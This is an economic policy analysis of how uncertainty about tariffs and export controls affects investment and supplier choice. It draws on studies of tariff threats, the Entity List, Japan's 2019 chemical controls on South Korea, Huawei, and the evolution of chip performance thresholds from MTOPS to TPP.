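Companies' statements support the idea that a small risk can matter. A representative of the toy company Mattel told Congress in 2000 that the risk of losing the low tariffs might be small, but the consequences would be "catastrophic" because the tariff on toys would rise to 70%. In the seven months from October 2000, when Congress approved the permanent status, more than 80 companies announced plans to move production to China. Some companies may have exaggerated their fears while lobbying for the change. The criticism about slow adjustment also applies to the job losses, and Alessandria, Khan and colleagues say employment trends support their account.

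### Threats that came to nothing

*Tariff Scares* (Crowley, Song and Meng, 2018) examines how firms react when a tariff threat appears, which evidence from a threat that ends cannot show. It uses customs records of about 193,000 Chinese exporters from 2000 to 2009. It identifies threats from antidumping duties, which governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap. These duties are rare but tend to spread from country to country. In any given year, a country had a 0.024% chance of imposing one on a particular product from a particular exporting country. If another country had done so the year before, the chance was 0.721%, 30 times as high.

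Crowley and colleagues selected cases in which one country imposed a duty and others did not follow. Exporters hit by the duty became less likely to enter those other markets with the same product, although the tariff there never changed. The probability of entry fell by 5.2% for manufacturers and 10% for trading companies. These exporters also became less likely to enter new markets with closely related products.

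A company that has just lost a market may stay out of new ones because it lacks the money to enter, which could be mistaken for a response to uncertainty. To check this, Crowley and colleagues separated countries that often use antidumping duties from those that rarely do. Entry fell only in the countries where a duty was a real possibility, whereas a shortage of money should have reduced entry everywhere. They estimate that the tariff scares, which affected only about 4% of products each year, reduced China's exports by $25.3 billion between 2001 and 2009.

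A similar effect is plausible with chip controls, since Japan and the Netherlands have followed American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese chipmaker that loses an American supplier might hesitate to build a production line around a Dutch supplier's equipment. The 5.2% is not an estimate of that effect, however, because selling in a new market is a different decision from relying on a new supplier.

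Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues studied investment at 1,482 listed American companies in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018. A year after a company began discussing trade uncertainty in its earnings calls, its stock of buildings and equipment was about 2% smaller than that of a comparable company that had not. The share of companies discussing trade uncertainty rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018. Together, these effects amount to a fall in US business investment of about 1%, or $23 billion. The estimate from a statistical model of the whole economy is a fall of 1% to 2%.

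Struggling companies may mention trade policy as an excuse. The results were similar with and without controls for each company's prospects and cash, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper also compares industries in 2018. Those with a larger rise in uncertainty invested less, while the share of an industry's costs subject to new tariffs had no clear effect. The possibility of tariffs apparently deterred investment more that year than actual tariffs did.

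### The tariffs and pauses of 2025

The United States raised, paused and lowered tariffs much faster in 2025 than in 2018. Equitable Growth's *Uncertainty created by ever-changing tariff policies harms U.S. economic growth* reports that the average US tariff on Chinese goods was as high as 127% in May 2025 and roughly 47% by the end of October.

Investors reacted strongly to both the tariffs and the pauses. Beyer, Tong and Zhou (2026), in *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations*, studied share prices after the April 2, 2025 tariff announcement. Prices fell most for companies that traded heavily with the United States and for those most sensitive to uncertainty, and these companies also recovered most when the government announced a pause. Trade exposure and sensitivity to uncertainty had effects of similar size. A pause can therefore quickly restore much of a company's market value,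 but the company may still not restart a factory it has canceled.

Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment*, examined companies' actual spending. They used an AI model to rate how companies described tariffs in about 21,500 investor calls, from −1 for a major threat to +1 for a major opportunity. Human readers scored a sample, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's (correlation 0.68). The researchers then compared 830 companies that viewed tariffs negatively with a weighted mix of other companies whose investment had followed the same path before 2025.

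Investment growth at the worried companies was about 7.5 percentage points lower on average during 2025 and about 15 points lower by the end of the year, though the margin of error is wide. Among companies with a negative view, about 10% reported postponing investment and about 8% reported bringing it forward to avoid the tariffs. One company had delayed about $375 million of projects.

Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that AI spending complicates the comparison, because much of it came from companies in the comparison group. They found almost no correlation between companies' views on AI and on tariffs. But that correlation weights every call equally, while the investment comparison gives more weight to big spenders, so a few large technology companies could still account for some of the gap. When they reweighted the companies to match total US business investment, the gap at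 the end of the year was about 12 points.

The study cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the tariffs themselves, since a company may dislike a tariff it is certain to pay. It also treats 2025 as a whole, so it doesn't show whether companies resumed projects when the government paused a tariff.

Constant revision can also leave companies unsure which rules apply today. In *Tariff Confusion*, Manova, Sampson and colleagues (2026) built a database of the 2025 tariff orders. For each product and country, they counted the relevant announcements and the ways an importer could calculate the tariff. They conclude that confusion about current tariffs reduced trade. The unclear terms of the November 2026 rule on rented computing power could have a similar effect.

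Estimates of the total cost of uncertainty in 2025 rely heavily on models. The European Central Bank found that trade policy uncertainty reduced economic activity in the euro area. The International Chamber of Commerce's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* reports that general economic policy uncertainty rose to almost 3.5 times its historical average. According to Area Development, the chamber estimates that this led to a loss of $202 billion in business investment across ten large economies, including $74 billion in the United States. The chamber represents businesses that want stable rules, so its estimate needs more support than it has so far.

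American imports nevertheless rose in 2025, and companies spent heavily on AI data centers. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) built a model to explain this. They calculate that without the investment boom, imports would have fallen by 10% and economic activity by 0.7%.

AI investors may care about uncertain rules even though they kept investing. The government gave AI products lighter tariff treatment (Axios, *The AI boom's hidden cost*, 2026). *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026) describes how AI equipment entered the country almost free of tariffs after an exemption in mid-2025. AI companies also had an unusually strong reason not to wait, because they expected that waiting would lose them a year of growth to their rivals.

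### Do the findings apply to export controls?

None of these studies measures uncertainty about export controls. The theory should still apply, since it requires only a sunk cost, a possible loss and the prospect of better information. The size of the effect is much less clear.

In the data center example, a tariff that reduced the project's value to $90 million would never make waiting worthwhile, but a control that cut off its chips and reduced its value to $30 million would do so once its probability passed 24%. The theory therefore suggests that a threatened export control should deter more investment than an equally likely tariff. The nearest comparison with a complete cutoff is in Handley and Limão's model, which calculates losses to consumers and does not measure lost investment. In that model, the tariff threat caused American consumers about half the losses that stopping all imports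 from China would have.

The loss also depends on what else the owner can do with its investment. A Malaysian data center that has to drop its Chinese customers can look for others, and can sell some of its chips if it gets permission, whereas Samsung cannot move its factory out of Xi'an. If the tariff evidence is a good guide, uncertainty about controls should affect chip factories more than data centers, and purpose-built data centers more than ordinary ones.

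Researchers could test some of this in the way they studied the tariff gap. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that makes 40% of its sales to affiliates of listed companies has much more to lose than one that makes 2%. If uncertainty about the rule's return deters investment, the first exporter should have cut investment more than the second as the November 2026 deadline approached. Researchers would need good ownership data to identify the affiliates. Licenses are harder to study because nobody outside the government knows how officials will decide.

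#### Deterring the other country's investment

Economists usually count investment lost to uncertain tariffs as a cost. A government that controls chip exports may want to cause that loss in China. Handley and Limão estimate that the United States held down Chinese exports for years by threatening tariffs it never imposed. Threatening an export control could similarly discourage Chinese companies from building data centers around American chips, while American companies kept their current sales.

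The deterrent effect on Chinese data centers is an inference too, and the threat would be hard to limit to them. It would also discourage American suppliers from adding capacity for Chinese customers, and South Korean companies from investing in their Chinese factories. A Chinese company that decides against American chips may still pursue AI by spending the money on Chinese chips or better software.

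#### Encouraging substitutes

The theory of waiting only partly supports the common argument that unpredictable American controls push China to make its own chips. Reversing the figures in the example, suppose a Chinese company can build a factory for substitute chips that is worth $150 million if the control returns and $30 million if it stays off. The company should build now only if p, the chance that the control returns, is above 76%. If p is between 24% and 76%, it is better to delay both the factory and the data center that needs American chips. A high chance that the control returns encourages investment in substitutes, and a firm ban would encourage it even more.

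The Chinese government can change this result by paying for security of supply. In the example, a subsidy of about $38 million for building immediately would lower the factory's threshold from 76% to 24%. Buyers may also pay extra for a second supplier as insurance. The simple model leaves out both responses, which could be large in China.

The tariff studies offer only indirect and mixed evidence on substitutes. VoxChina's *Anxiety or Pain?* summarizes research finding that uncertainty during the trade war lowered Chinese listed companies' investment, research spending and profits. That counts against the idea that uncertainty generally stimulates innovation, but most of these companies were not making replacements for American goods. In Handley and Limão's model, the threat to Chinese exporters raised American manufacturers' sales by about 1.3% because it kept some competitors out. Chinese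 chipmakers could benefit in the same way when the threat of a control keeps American chips out of Chinese data centers.

In 2025, American companies more clearly changed suppliers than sharply increased investment. Among companies that viewed tariffs negatively and mentioned a change in their investment plans, about two thirds intended to invest more, perhaps to adapt their supply chains. But Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues found no sign that companies that discussed reorganizing their supply chains increased their spending faster. According to the Cato Institute's *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions*, American firms mostly moved their purchases to countries with less tariff uncertainty, not to domestic producers. Chinese buyers of advanced AI chips have no comparable foreign supplier to switch to, so if they also wanted predictable supply, they would turn to Chinese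 chipmakers, if those chipmakers can make enough chips.

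## What do export controls do, and does lifting them undo it?

Economists have measured the effects of some actual export controls and of the threat of tariffs. The best evidence on how controls affect companies comes from the Entity List, and the best evidence on lifting them comes from Japan, which restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korean chipmakers in 2019 and lifted the restrictions in 2023.

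### American suppliers lose customers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compares each company, from three years before a listing to three years after, with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

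The suppliers cut ties with listed customers, as BIS intended. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that these customers would resell to listed companies or be listed next. Over three years, the suppliers did not make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

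The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their number of employees by 6.6%, relative to similar companies. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks lent them less, charged them more and set shorter repayment terms. The suppliers' spending on buildings and equipment did not change significantly, which suggests that they still expected to need their capacity.

Suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after a listing, or $857 million per supplier. Crosignani and colleagues multiply this by 156 suppliers to get a total loss of about $130 billion. That total is less reliable than the percentage. It implies an average company worth about $34 billion, so it depends heavily on a few very large companies. It also reflects the losses investors feared rather than the companies' eventual losses.

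The revenue and employment figures may be somewhat high too. The main analysis leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Including them gives similar but noisier results. The company accounts also end in 2022, before the AI boom. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales and still grew quickly because customers elsewhere wanted more chips, but a supplier with a less popular product cannot count on that demand.

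BIS can remove a company from the Entity List more easily than it can restore the sales that suppliers gave up out of caution, because it never prohibited those sales and so has no rule to lift.

### Chinese companies find other suppliers

The listed Chinese companies adjusted faster. Crosignani and colleagues found that they formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers after losing American ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at the non-US companies that already supplied them, especially those in US-allied countries.

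A count of new suppliers does not show whether their parts were as good as the ones they replaced. Huawei found many Chinese suppliers after 2019, but its revenue still fell sharply in 2021.

Studies disagree about how American export controls affect Chinese innovation. Crosignani and colleagues cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), which found that the controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that, in the technology fields the United States restricted, Chinese applications to the US patent office fell by 9% to 40% relative to applications at the European and world patent offices. Applications at those offices also fell. The paper suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to innovate once their American market shrank.

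These findings may be compatible, because a company that no longer expects to sell in the United States has little reason to pay for an American patent, even if its engineers are inventing as much as before. Patents filed abroad are therefore a poor measure of how well a company is replacing American parts at home.

A longer trend complicates both results. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them. China produced 1% of that science in 2000 and 26% in 2025, and it overtook the United States in 2021. The rise began long before the recent controls, so they cannot have started it. But the measure covers Chinese patents in all fields, so China's share could grow through work in areas like chemistry without China becoming able to make advanced chips.

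### Three chemicals for South Korea

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea, effective three days later. Exporters had been able to send many shipments under one license. They now had to apply for a license for each contract, and the government could refuse.

Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. But South Korea's Supreme Court had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, later linked the controls to that dispute in his memoir.

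Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compared South Korea's imports from Japan with their average over the previous 18 months.

| Chemical | Use | Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Average from July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of imports, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Printing circuit patterns | 92% higher | 10% higher | 93.6%, then 93.8% |
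| Fluorinated polyimide | Protecting display panels | 9% higher | 17% lower | 44.6%, then 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning chips | 83% lower | 88% lower | 42.8%, then 10.9% |

Kim attributes the differences to how much South Korea initially depended on Japan for each product. Chipmakers had almost no other source of photoresist, so they stockpiled it. They already bought more than half of their imported hydrogen fluoride elsewhere, so they could switch. In Kim's model, Japan's initial share of imports is enough to reproduce most of the pattern.

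Morita Chemical, which had sent over 90% of its exports to South Korea, could not get a permit to ship hydrogen fluoride there for six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. Its annual profit fell by 90%. This contradicts Kim's further claim that Japan never blocked shipments, which would mean that the threat alone changed trade. For Morita's customers, the license requirement was a ban during those six months, so at least some of the fall in trade in July 2019 was not their choice.

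Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the restricted chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and of similar products. They found that exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, but found no clear fall in the other two chemicals. They offer another reason why hydrogen fluoride fared worst. It can be used to make chemical weapons, so Japanese officials examine it more strictly.

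That result is weak evidence about photoresist. Japan mainly restricted the kind used with extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. That kind makes up less than 1% of its customs category by weight, so even a complete halt would have been hard to see in the category's total.

Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% that quarter. They suggest that companies put off buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. Another possible cause is weak demand for memory chips in 2019. Lithography machines are also so expensive that a few postponed deliveries could explain the drop.

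### How much South Korea really replaced

South Korea replaced much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but it is unclear how. In Kim's data, China's share of imports rose by 20 percentage points and Taiwan's by 10, yet the value of imports from China fell by about 35%. Makioka and Zhang use a broader category, in which imports from China rose. If Kim's figures are right, domestic production must have replaced more of the lost supply, unless chipmakers used up stocks or needed less hydrogen fluoride.

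Domestic production in South Korea grew. Mizuho Bank (2023) reports that Soulbrain began mass-producing very pure hydrogen fluoride in January 2020, and that SK Materials began producing it as a gas that June. Soulbrain doubled its planned output of the liquid form, according to ETNews.

Much of the apparent shift away from Japanese photoresist was only a change of route. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls raised the value of imports from Belgium about tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly through a higher price per kilogram. This is consistent with a switch to the expensive kind that Japan had restricted. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company. Kim reports that Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from it.

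The official statistics can therefore overstate how independent of Japanese suppliers South Korea became. Asia Business Daily's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* reports that Japan's share of photoresist imports fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% in 2022. Some of that fall reflects Japanese companies shipping from outside Japan. Tokyo Ohka, another Japanese supplier, also started making the restricted kind of photoresist inside South Korea in 2021, and that output does not count as an import. An earlier version of Makioka and Zhang (2023) likewise found that Japanese companies' affiliates in South Korea produced more after the controls.

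Japan's controls therefore moved some production out of Japan without taking the business away from Japanese companies. Companies with a foreign plant kept their customers, while Morita, which depended on exporting from Japan, lost its customers.

Fluorinated polyimide is the hardest to judge. Japan supplied 21% of South Korea's imports in Makioka and Zhang's data for 2018, 45% in Kim's, and around 90% after 2020 according to a Korean trade association. These figures evidently cover different products, and the restricted material is only a small part of the broader product categories.

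### What came back

Japan lifted the controls on March 23, 2023 (Takenaka 2023, Reuters). In *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), Japan's trade ministry, METI, cited improvements in South Korea's own export controls. Politics had also changed, as South Korea had just proposed to compensate the forced laborers through a third party.

Japan supplied more than 40% of South Korea's imported hydrogen fluoride in 2018 and around 10% from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 its share rose above 20%, according to Asia Business Daily. Japan regained about a third of the share it had lost, and the controls were gone for only nine months of that year. Its share of all the hydrogen fluoride South Korean chipmakers used was probably lower, because import statistics leave out domestic sales by Soulbrain and SK Materials. A Morita official did not expect exports to return to their old level, and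 the company was looking for customers in the United States.

On the day the controls ended, Mizuho Bank said that exports of hydrogen fluoride were unlikely to recover. So far, it appears that exports have risen, but that the bank was right that Japan would not quickly regain its old position.

### Why a substitute stays

South Korean chipmakers had known since the 2011 earthquake in Japan that they depended too much on Japanese materials. According to Mizuho Bank, they did little about it because testing a substitute meant stopping a working production line, and Japanese chemicals were the most efficient choice. Japan's export controls made the tests worth the trouble. Once a Korean product had passed, the chipmakers had no strong reason to repeat the process to switch back.

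A buyer should return to its old supplier only if:

yearly saving × years > cost of switching back + chance of another control × loss from it

Suppose the Japanese chemical would save a chipmaker $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in total, but testing it and readjusting the production line would cost $6 million. If the company is sure that the control will not return, it should switch back. If it sees a 20% chance of another cutoff that would cost it $30 million, the expected loss of $6 million raises the cost of switching to $12 million, so it should stay with the Korean supplier. The company would break even if the chance of another cutoff were about 13%.

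Buyers can therefore stay with a substitute because of the cost of switching back or because they fear another control. A government can do nothing about the cost, but it can reduce the fear. Suspending a control for a few months does little to reduce it, since the buyer knows when the control is due to return. A buyer can also split its orders between the two suppliers, which would explain a partial recovery like Japan's.

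Export controls also change the companies that replace the restricted supplier. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that South Korean companies able to make the materials Japan had restricted built more production capacity and sold more, but did not spend more on research. Government subsidies did not raise their research spending either. These companies apparently already knew how to make the chemicals but had lacked customers. Their new plants remained after Japan lifted the controls.

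A second paper by Kim, *When Export Controls Backfire*, finds that South Korean producers gained revenue in sectors where Japan had been the main supplier. Their exports rose and their prices fell, which Kim attributes to economies of scale. If that is right, a control can make the substitute cheaper, so the old supplier faces a stronger competitor when the control is lifted. Imports from Japan fell even for goods that the controls did not cover, so South Korean buyers seem to have treated the controls on the three chemicals as a warning.

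South Korea may still have lost overall. *The other trade war* (Balistreri and Shin, 2022) uses a simulation to estimate that the controls and a Korean boycott of Japanese goods together cost South Korea $1.0 billion and Japan $346 million. It does not separate the effects of the two measures.

Trade in a standard commodity can return much faster. When sanctions on Iran eased in January 2016, its crude oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. Refineries that had used Iranian oil could use it again without months of testing. Large European banks were slower to return, partly because they feared the remaining American sanctions. AI chips are more like hydrogen fluoride than oil, because a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its software and retrain its engineers.

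### Three years to find a supplier

American companies faced a similar choice when the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. *Bank Financing of Global Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Brussevich and colleagues, 2024) matched records of shipments to American ports with records of bank loans, and compared companies that had been importing the affected products from China with other importers.

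The affected companies became 82% more likely to drop a Chinese supplier and 90% more likely to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. Finding one took nearly three years on average, according to NBER's *Financial Institutions and Supply Chain Dynamics*. Companies that already had a supplier in another Asian country found new ones about three times as fast. The search cost the average importer $1.9 million, or 5% of its annual sales.

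The study does not show what happens when a tariff ends. But a company that has spent three years and 5% of a year's sales on finding a supplier is unlikely to drop it as soon as the old one becomes cheaper. A company that is still searching when a government suspends a restriction may continue, because it has already paid for part of the search and expects to need a new supplier. The Affiliates Rule has been suspended for 14 months so far, less than half the length of the average search.

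Buyers also accept higher prices. Mint cites the McKinsey Global Institute's finding that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025 and that other suppliers made up for roughly two thirds of the drop. Laptops from Southeast Asia cost 20% more on average than those previously imported from China, though differences between models could explain some of that gap.

### Do the controls protect Huawei?

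Jensen Huang told members of Congress on December 1, 2026, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. According to the summary of his argument in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huawei can use that market to increase production, improve its chips and set standards. The South Korean evidence supports him on two points, that buyers who lose a foreign supplier help domestic suppliers grow and that not all of them return to the foreign one.

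Supporters of the controls reply that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are good evidence for this, because they protected Chinese chipmakers while Washington was willing to sell. The long rise in Chinese science also suggests that the policy does not depend on US actions.

They also argue that the controls still work, citing testimony that they have slowed China's progress in AI chips. Soulbrain could buy whatever equipment it needed to purify hydrogen fluoride, but Huawei's manufacturers cannot legally buy the best chipmaking machines, and Huawei has trouble getting enough advanced memory. A protected market is worth much less to Huawei because it cannot make enough chips to supply that market.

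Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues expected several times as many, partly because Huawei still had processors that TSMC had made. Both estimates are more than a year old and were made before Huawei would have used up its stockpiles.

Prices and purchases in 2026 are better evidence that China is still short of computing power. Chinese companies paid steeply rising prices for H200 servers, ordered weaker Nvidia graphics cards in bulk and rented chips abroad. They would have had little reason to do this if Chinese chips were equally good, cheap and plentiful. The export controls may not have caused the whole shortage, since China's own import limits also kept chips out and demand for AI chips rose everywhere.

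Huang's argument therefore depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, each Nvidia chip that the United States keeps out of China is a sale for Huawei. If it already sells every chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out mainly lets it charge more. Higher profits could still pay for new factories, but that takes longer, and the Chinese government could provide the money anyway.

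For now, the second description seems more accurate, but that may change. If Huawei's suppliers learn to make enough memory and processors, its main constraint will be finding buyers, and the case for selling American chips will get stronger. But by then many Chinese companies will have adapted their software to Huawei's chips, so lifting the controls will win back fewer of them.

### Evidence that would help to settle it

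Huawei's unsold stock and delivery times would show whether it is short of buyers or short of chips. Long waits and little unsold stock would count against the idea that American controls are giving it sales it badly needs. Huawei does not publish these figures for its AI chips, but its large customers know how long they wait for deliveries.

The H200 deliveries that began in August 2026 offer a small test of whether American sales take business from Huawei. If ByteDance and Tencent ordered fewer Huawei chips after they received H200s, the sales do take business from Huawei. If they ordered just as many, they are mostly buying H200s in addition to Huawei chips. The Chinese government could spoil this test by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in return for an import license.

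Researchers could also compare chips that the United States restricts with chips that it does not, since China subsidizes both. If Chinese producers gained market share equally fast in both groups after October 2022, China's policy would be the more likely cause. A faster gain in the restricted group would support Huang. The comparison would need to account for advanced chips being harder to make, which could hide an effect of the controls.

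The gap between the price of a server in China and the price of the same server in other countries would measure how tightly the limits bind. If the gap closed while Chinese demand was still growing and imports and rentals stayed flat, that would suggest Chinese chips had become good substitutes.

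## How can a technical limit keep up with better chips?

A fixed limit on computing power goes out of date in two ways. Ordinary products get faster until they exceed it, so the government ends up restricting goods that are on sale everywhere. Designers also make products that fall just below it. The first problem dominated American controls on computers in the 1990s, and the second has dominated the controls on AI chips.

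### The computer limits of the 1990s

The Commerce Department used to rate computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records that in 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license. From 1996 the limits in the table applied to civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

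| Announced | License limit in MTOPS | Times the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| Late 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit doubled about every 15 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license for China under the 1996 limit.

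Congress tried to slow the increases. Its defense act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, five agencies had ten days to object, and if any one of them did, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

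The six-month wait applied to the notification level but not to the license limit, so the two differed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that President Clinton raised the license limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately in August 2000, but exporters still had to notify Commerce of anything above 12,500 until February 26, 2001. The notification level then rose to 28,000, although Clinton had already announced a limit of 85,000. It stayed at 28,000 for 22 days and rose to 85,000 on March 20, according to vLex (2001).

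The act also required the president to explain what each increase would mean for national security. In practice the government looked at what the industry was about to sell, and chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to offer a 26,000 MTOPS machine widely in early 2001. The act required the president to report all potential military uses of computers at the new level, but GAO found only 22 in the August 2000 report. An earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS, finding that the justification focused on how widely available such computers were.

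GAO's more basic objection was that the limit applied to single machines. Buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking them added only 10% to 30% to the cost. MTOPS also depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and did not reflect how fast the processor could fetch data from memory.

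In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of operations per second and give extra weight to a design typical of specialized supercomputers. It set the limit at 0.75, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they chose that number. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyze every military use. This is a reasonable defense, but the department had not asked Congress to change the requirement for that analysis.

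### Chips built to pass the test

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a license for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the scale that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but connections of 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

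BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition on connections and added a new measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

According to Mondaq, a chip now needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS also created a band for weaker chips, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could notify BIS of a sale in this band and learn within 25 days whether they needed a license.

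The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Connections (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No license | No license |

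Dropping the condition on connections was enough to capture the A800 and H800, because both have a TPP above 4,800. Officials said the density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily, but it matters more for small chips. If a company divided an H100 into eight chips, each would have a TPP of only about 1,980 but would still need a license because its density would be 19.4.

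Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the lower band on both measures. It gave the chip the H100's full connection speed, which BIS no longer counted, and faster memory, which BIS had never counted. The density threshold still made this expensive, because an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 for 15% of the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.7 times the H20's performance in AI number formats.

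Gaming cards followed the same pattern. Chips that are not for data centers are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a version for China with about 4,700.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued corrections in April 2024 that answered companies' questions but did not change these limits. Its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* explains, for example, that a computer needs the same advance notification as the chip inside it. BIS closed the gap that had allowed exports of the H20 only in April 2025, when it issued a letter 18 months after the 2023 revision.

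### A limit below everything on sale

The memory controls of December 2024 were harder to design around. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS restricted any stack of high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Every stack in production exceeded that limit. For example, a stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimeters moves about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Its maker would have to cut its speed by more than two thirds to meet the limit, and few buyers would want such a slow stack.

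But BIS did not apply this limit to memory already built into a chip, so until April 2025 a Chinese company could still get high-bandwidth memory without a license by buying an H20.

The same rule changed the definition of advanced computer memory. The old definition relied on the size of a feature in the circuit, but manufacturers had made cells more compact and stacked them to fit in more memory without shrinking that feature. The new definition uses the area of a cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter, which are closer to what BIS wants to limit.

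### What firms found hard

GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024) reviewed the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, using 145 public comments and seven interviews with companies, a lawyer and industry associations. It sorted the difficulties they raised into ten categories, including unclear and complex rules, the cost of compliance, too little time, and lost business.

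Repeated revision makes several of the other categories worse, though it was not a category itself. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. A company whose engineers disagree has to settle the question again whenever the text changes, and so do its suppliers, which can number in the thousands. Some companies stopped exporting until they understood the rules, while others hired staff and outside lawyers.

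The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the Government Accountability Office that it made the rules binding before taking comments partly to prevent stockpiling. Some companies wanted BIS to publish proposals first, though some also said it had become better at dealing with their problems. BIS conceded in the December 2024 rule that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". It issued that rule while still working through comments on the previous three.

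GAO's review shows what companies complained about, but not how much each problem cost them. GAO relied on BIS's own summaries of the comments, and the people it interviewed did not agree on which problems mattered most.

### Scheduled reviews and market-based limits

In December 1997, officials, industry representatives and academics met and recommended reviewing any export control measure every two years. Between reviews, companies would know which products they could sell. The main objection is that computers improve too much in two years. At the pace of the late 1990s, a limit that kept up with them would have almost tripled between reviews. If BIS had waited two years after October 2022, Nvidia could have sold the A800 and H800 for another year.

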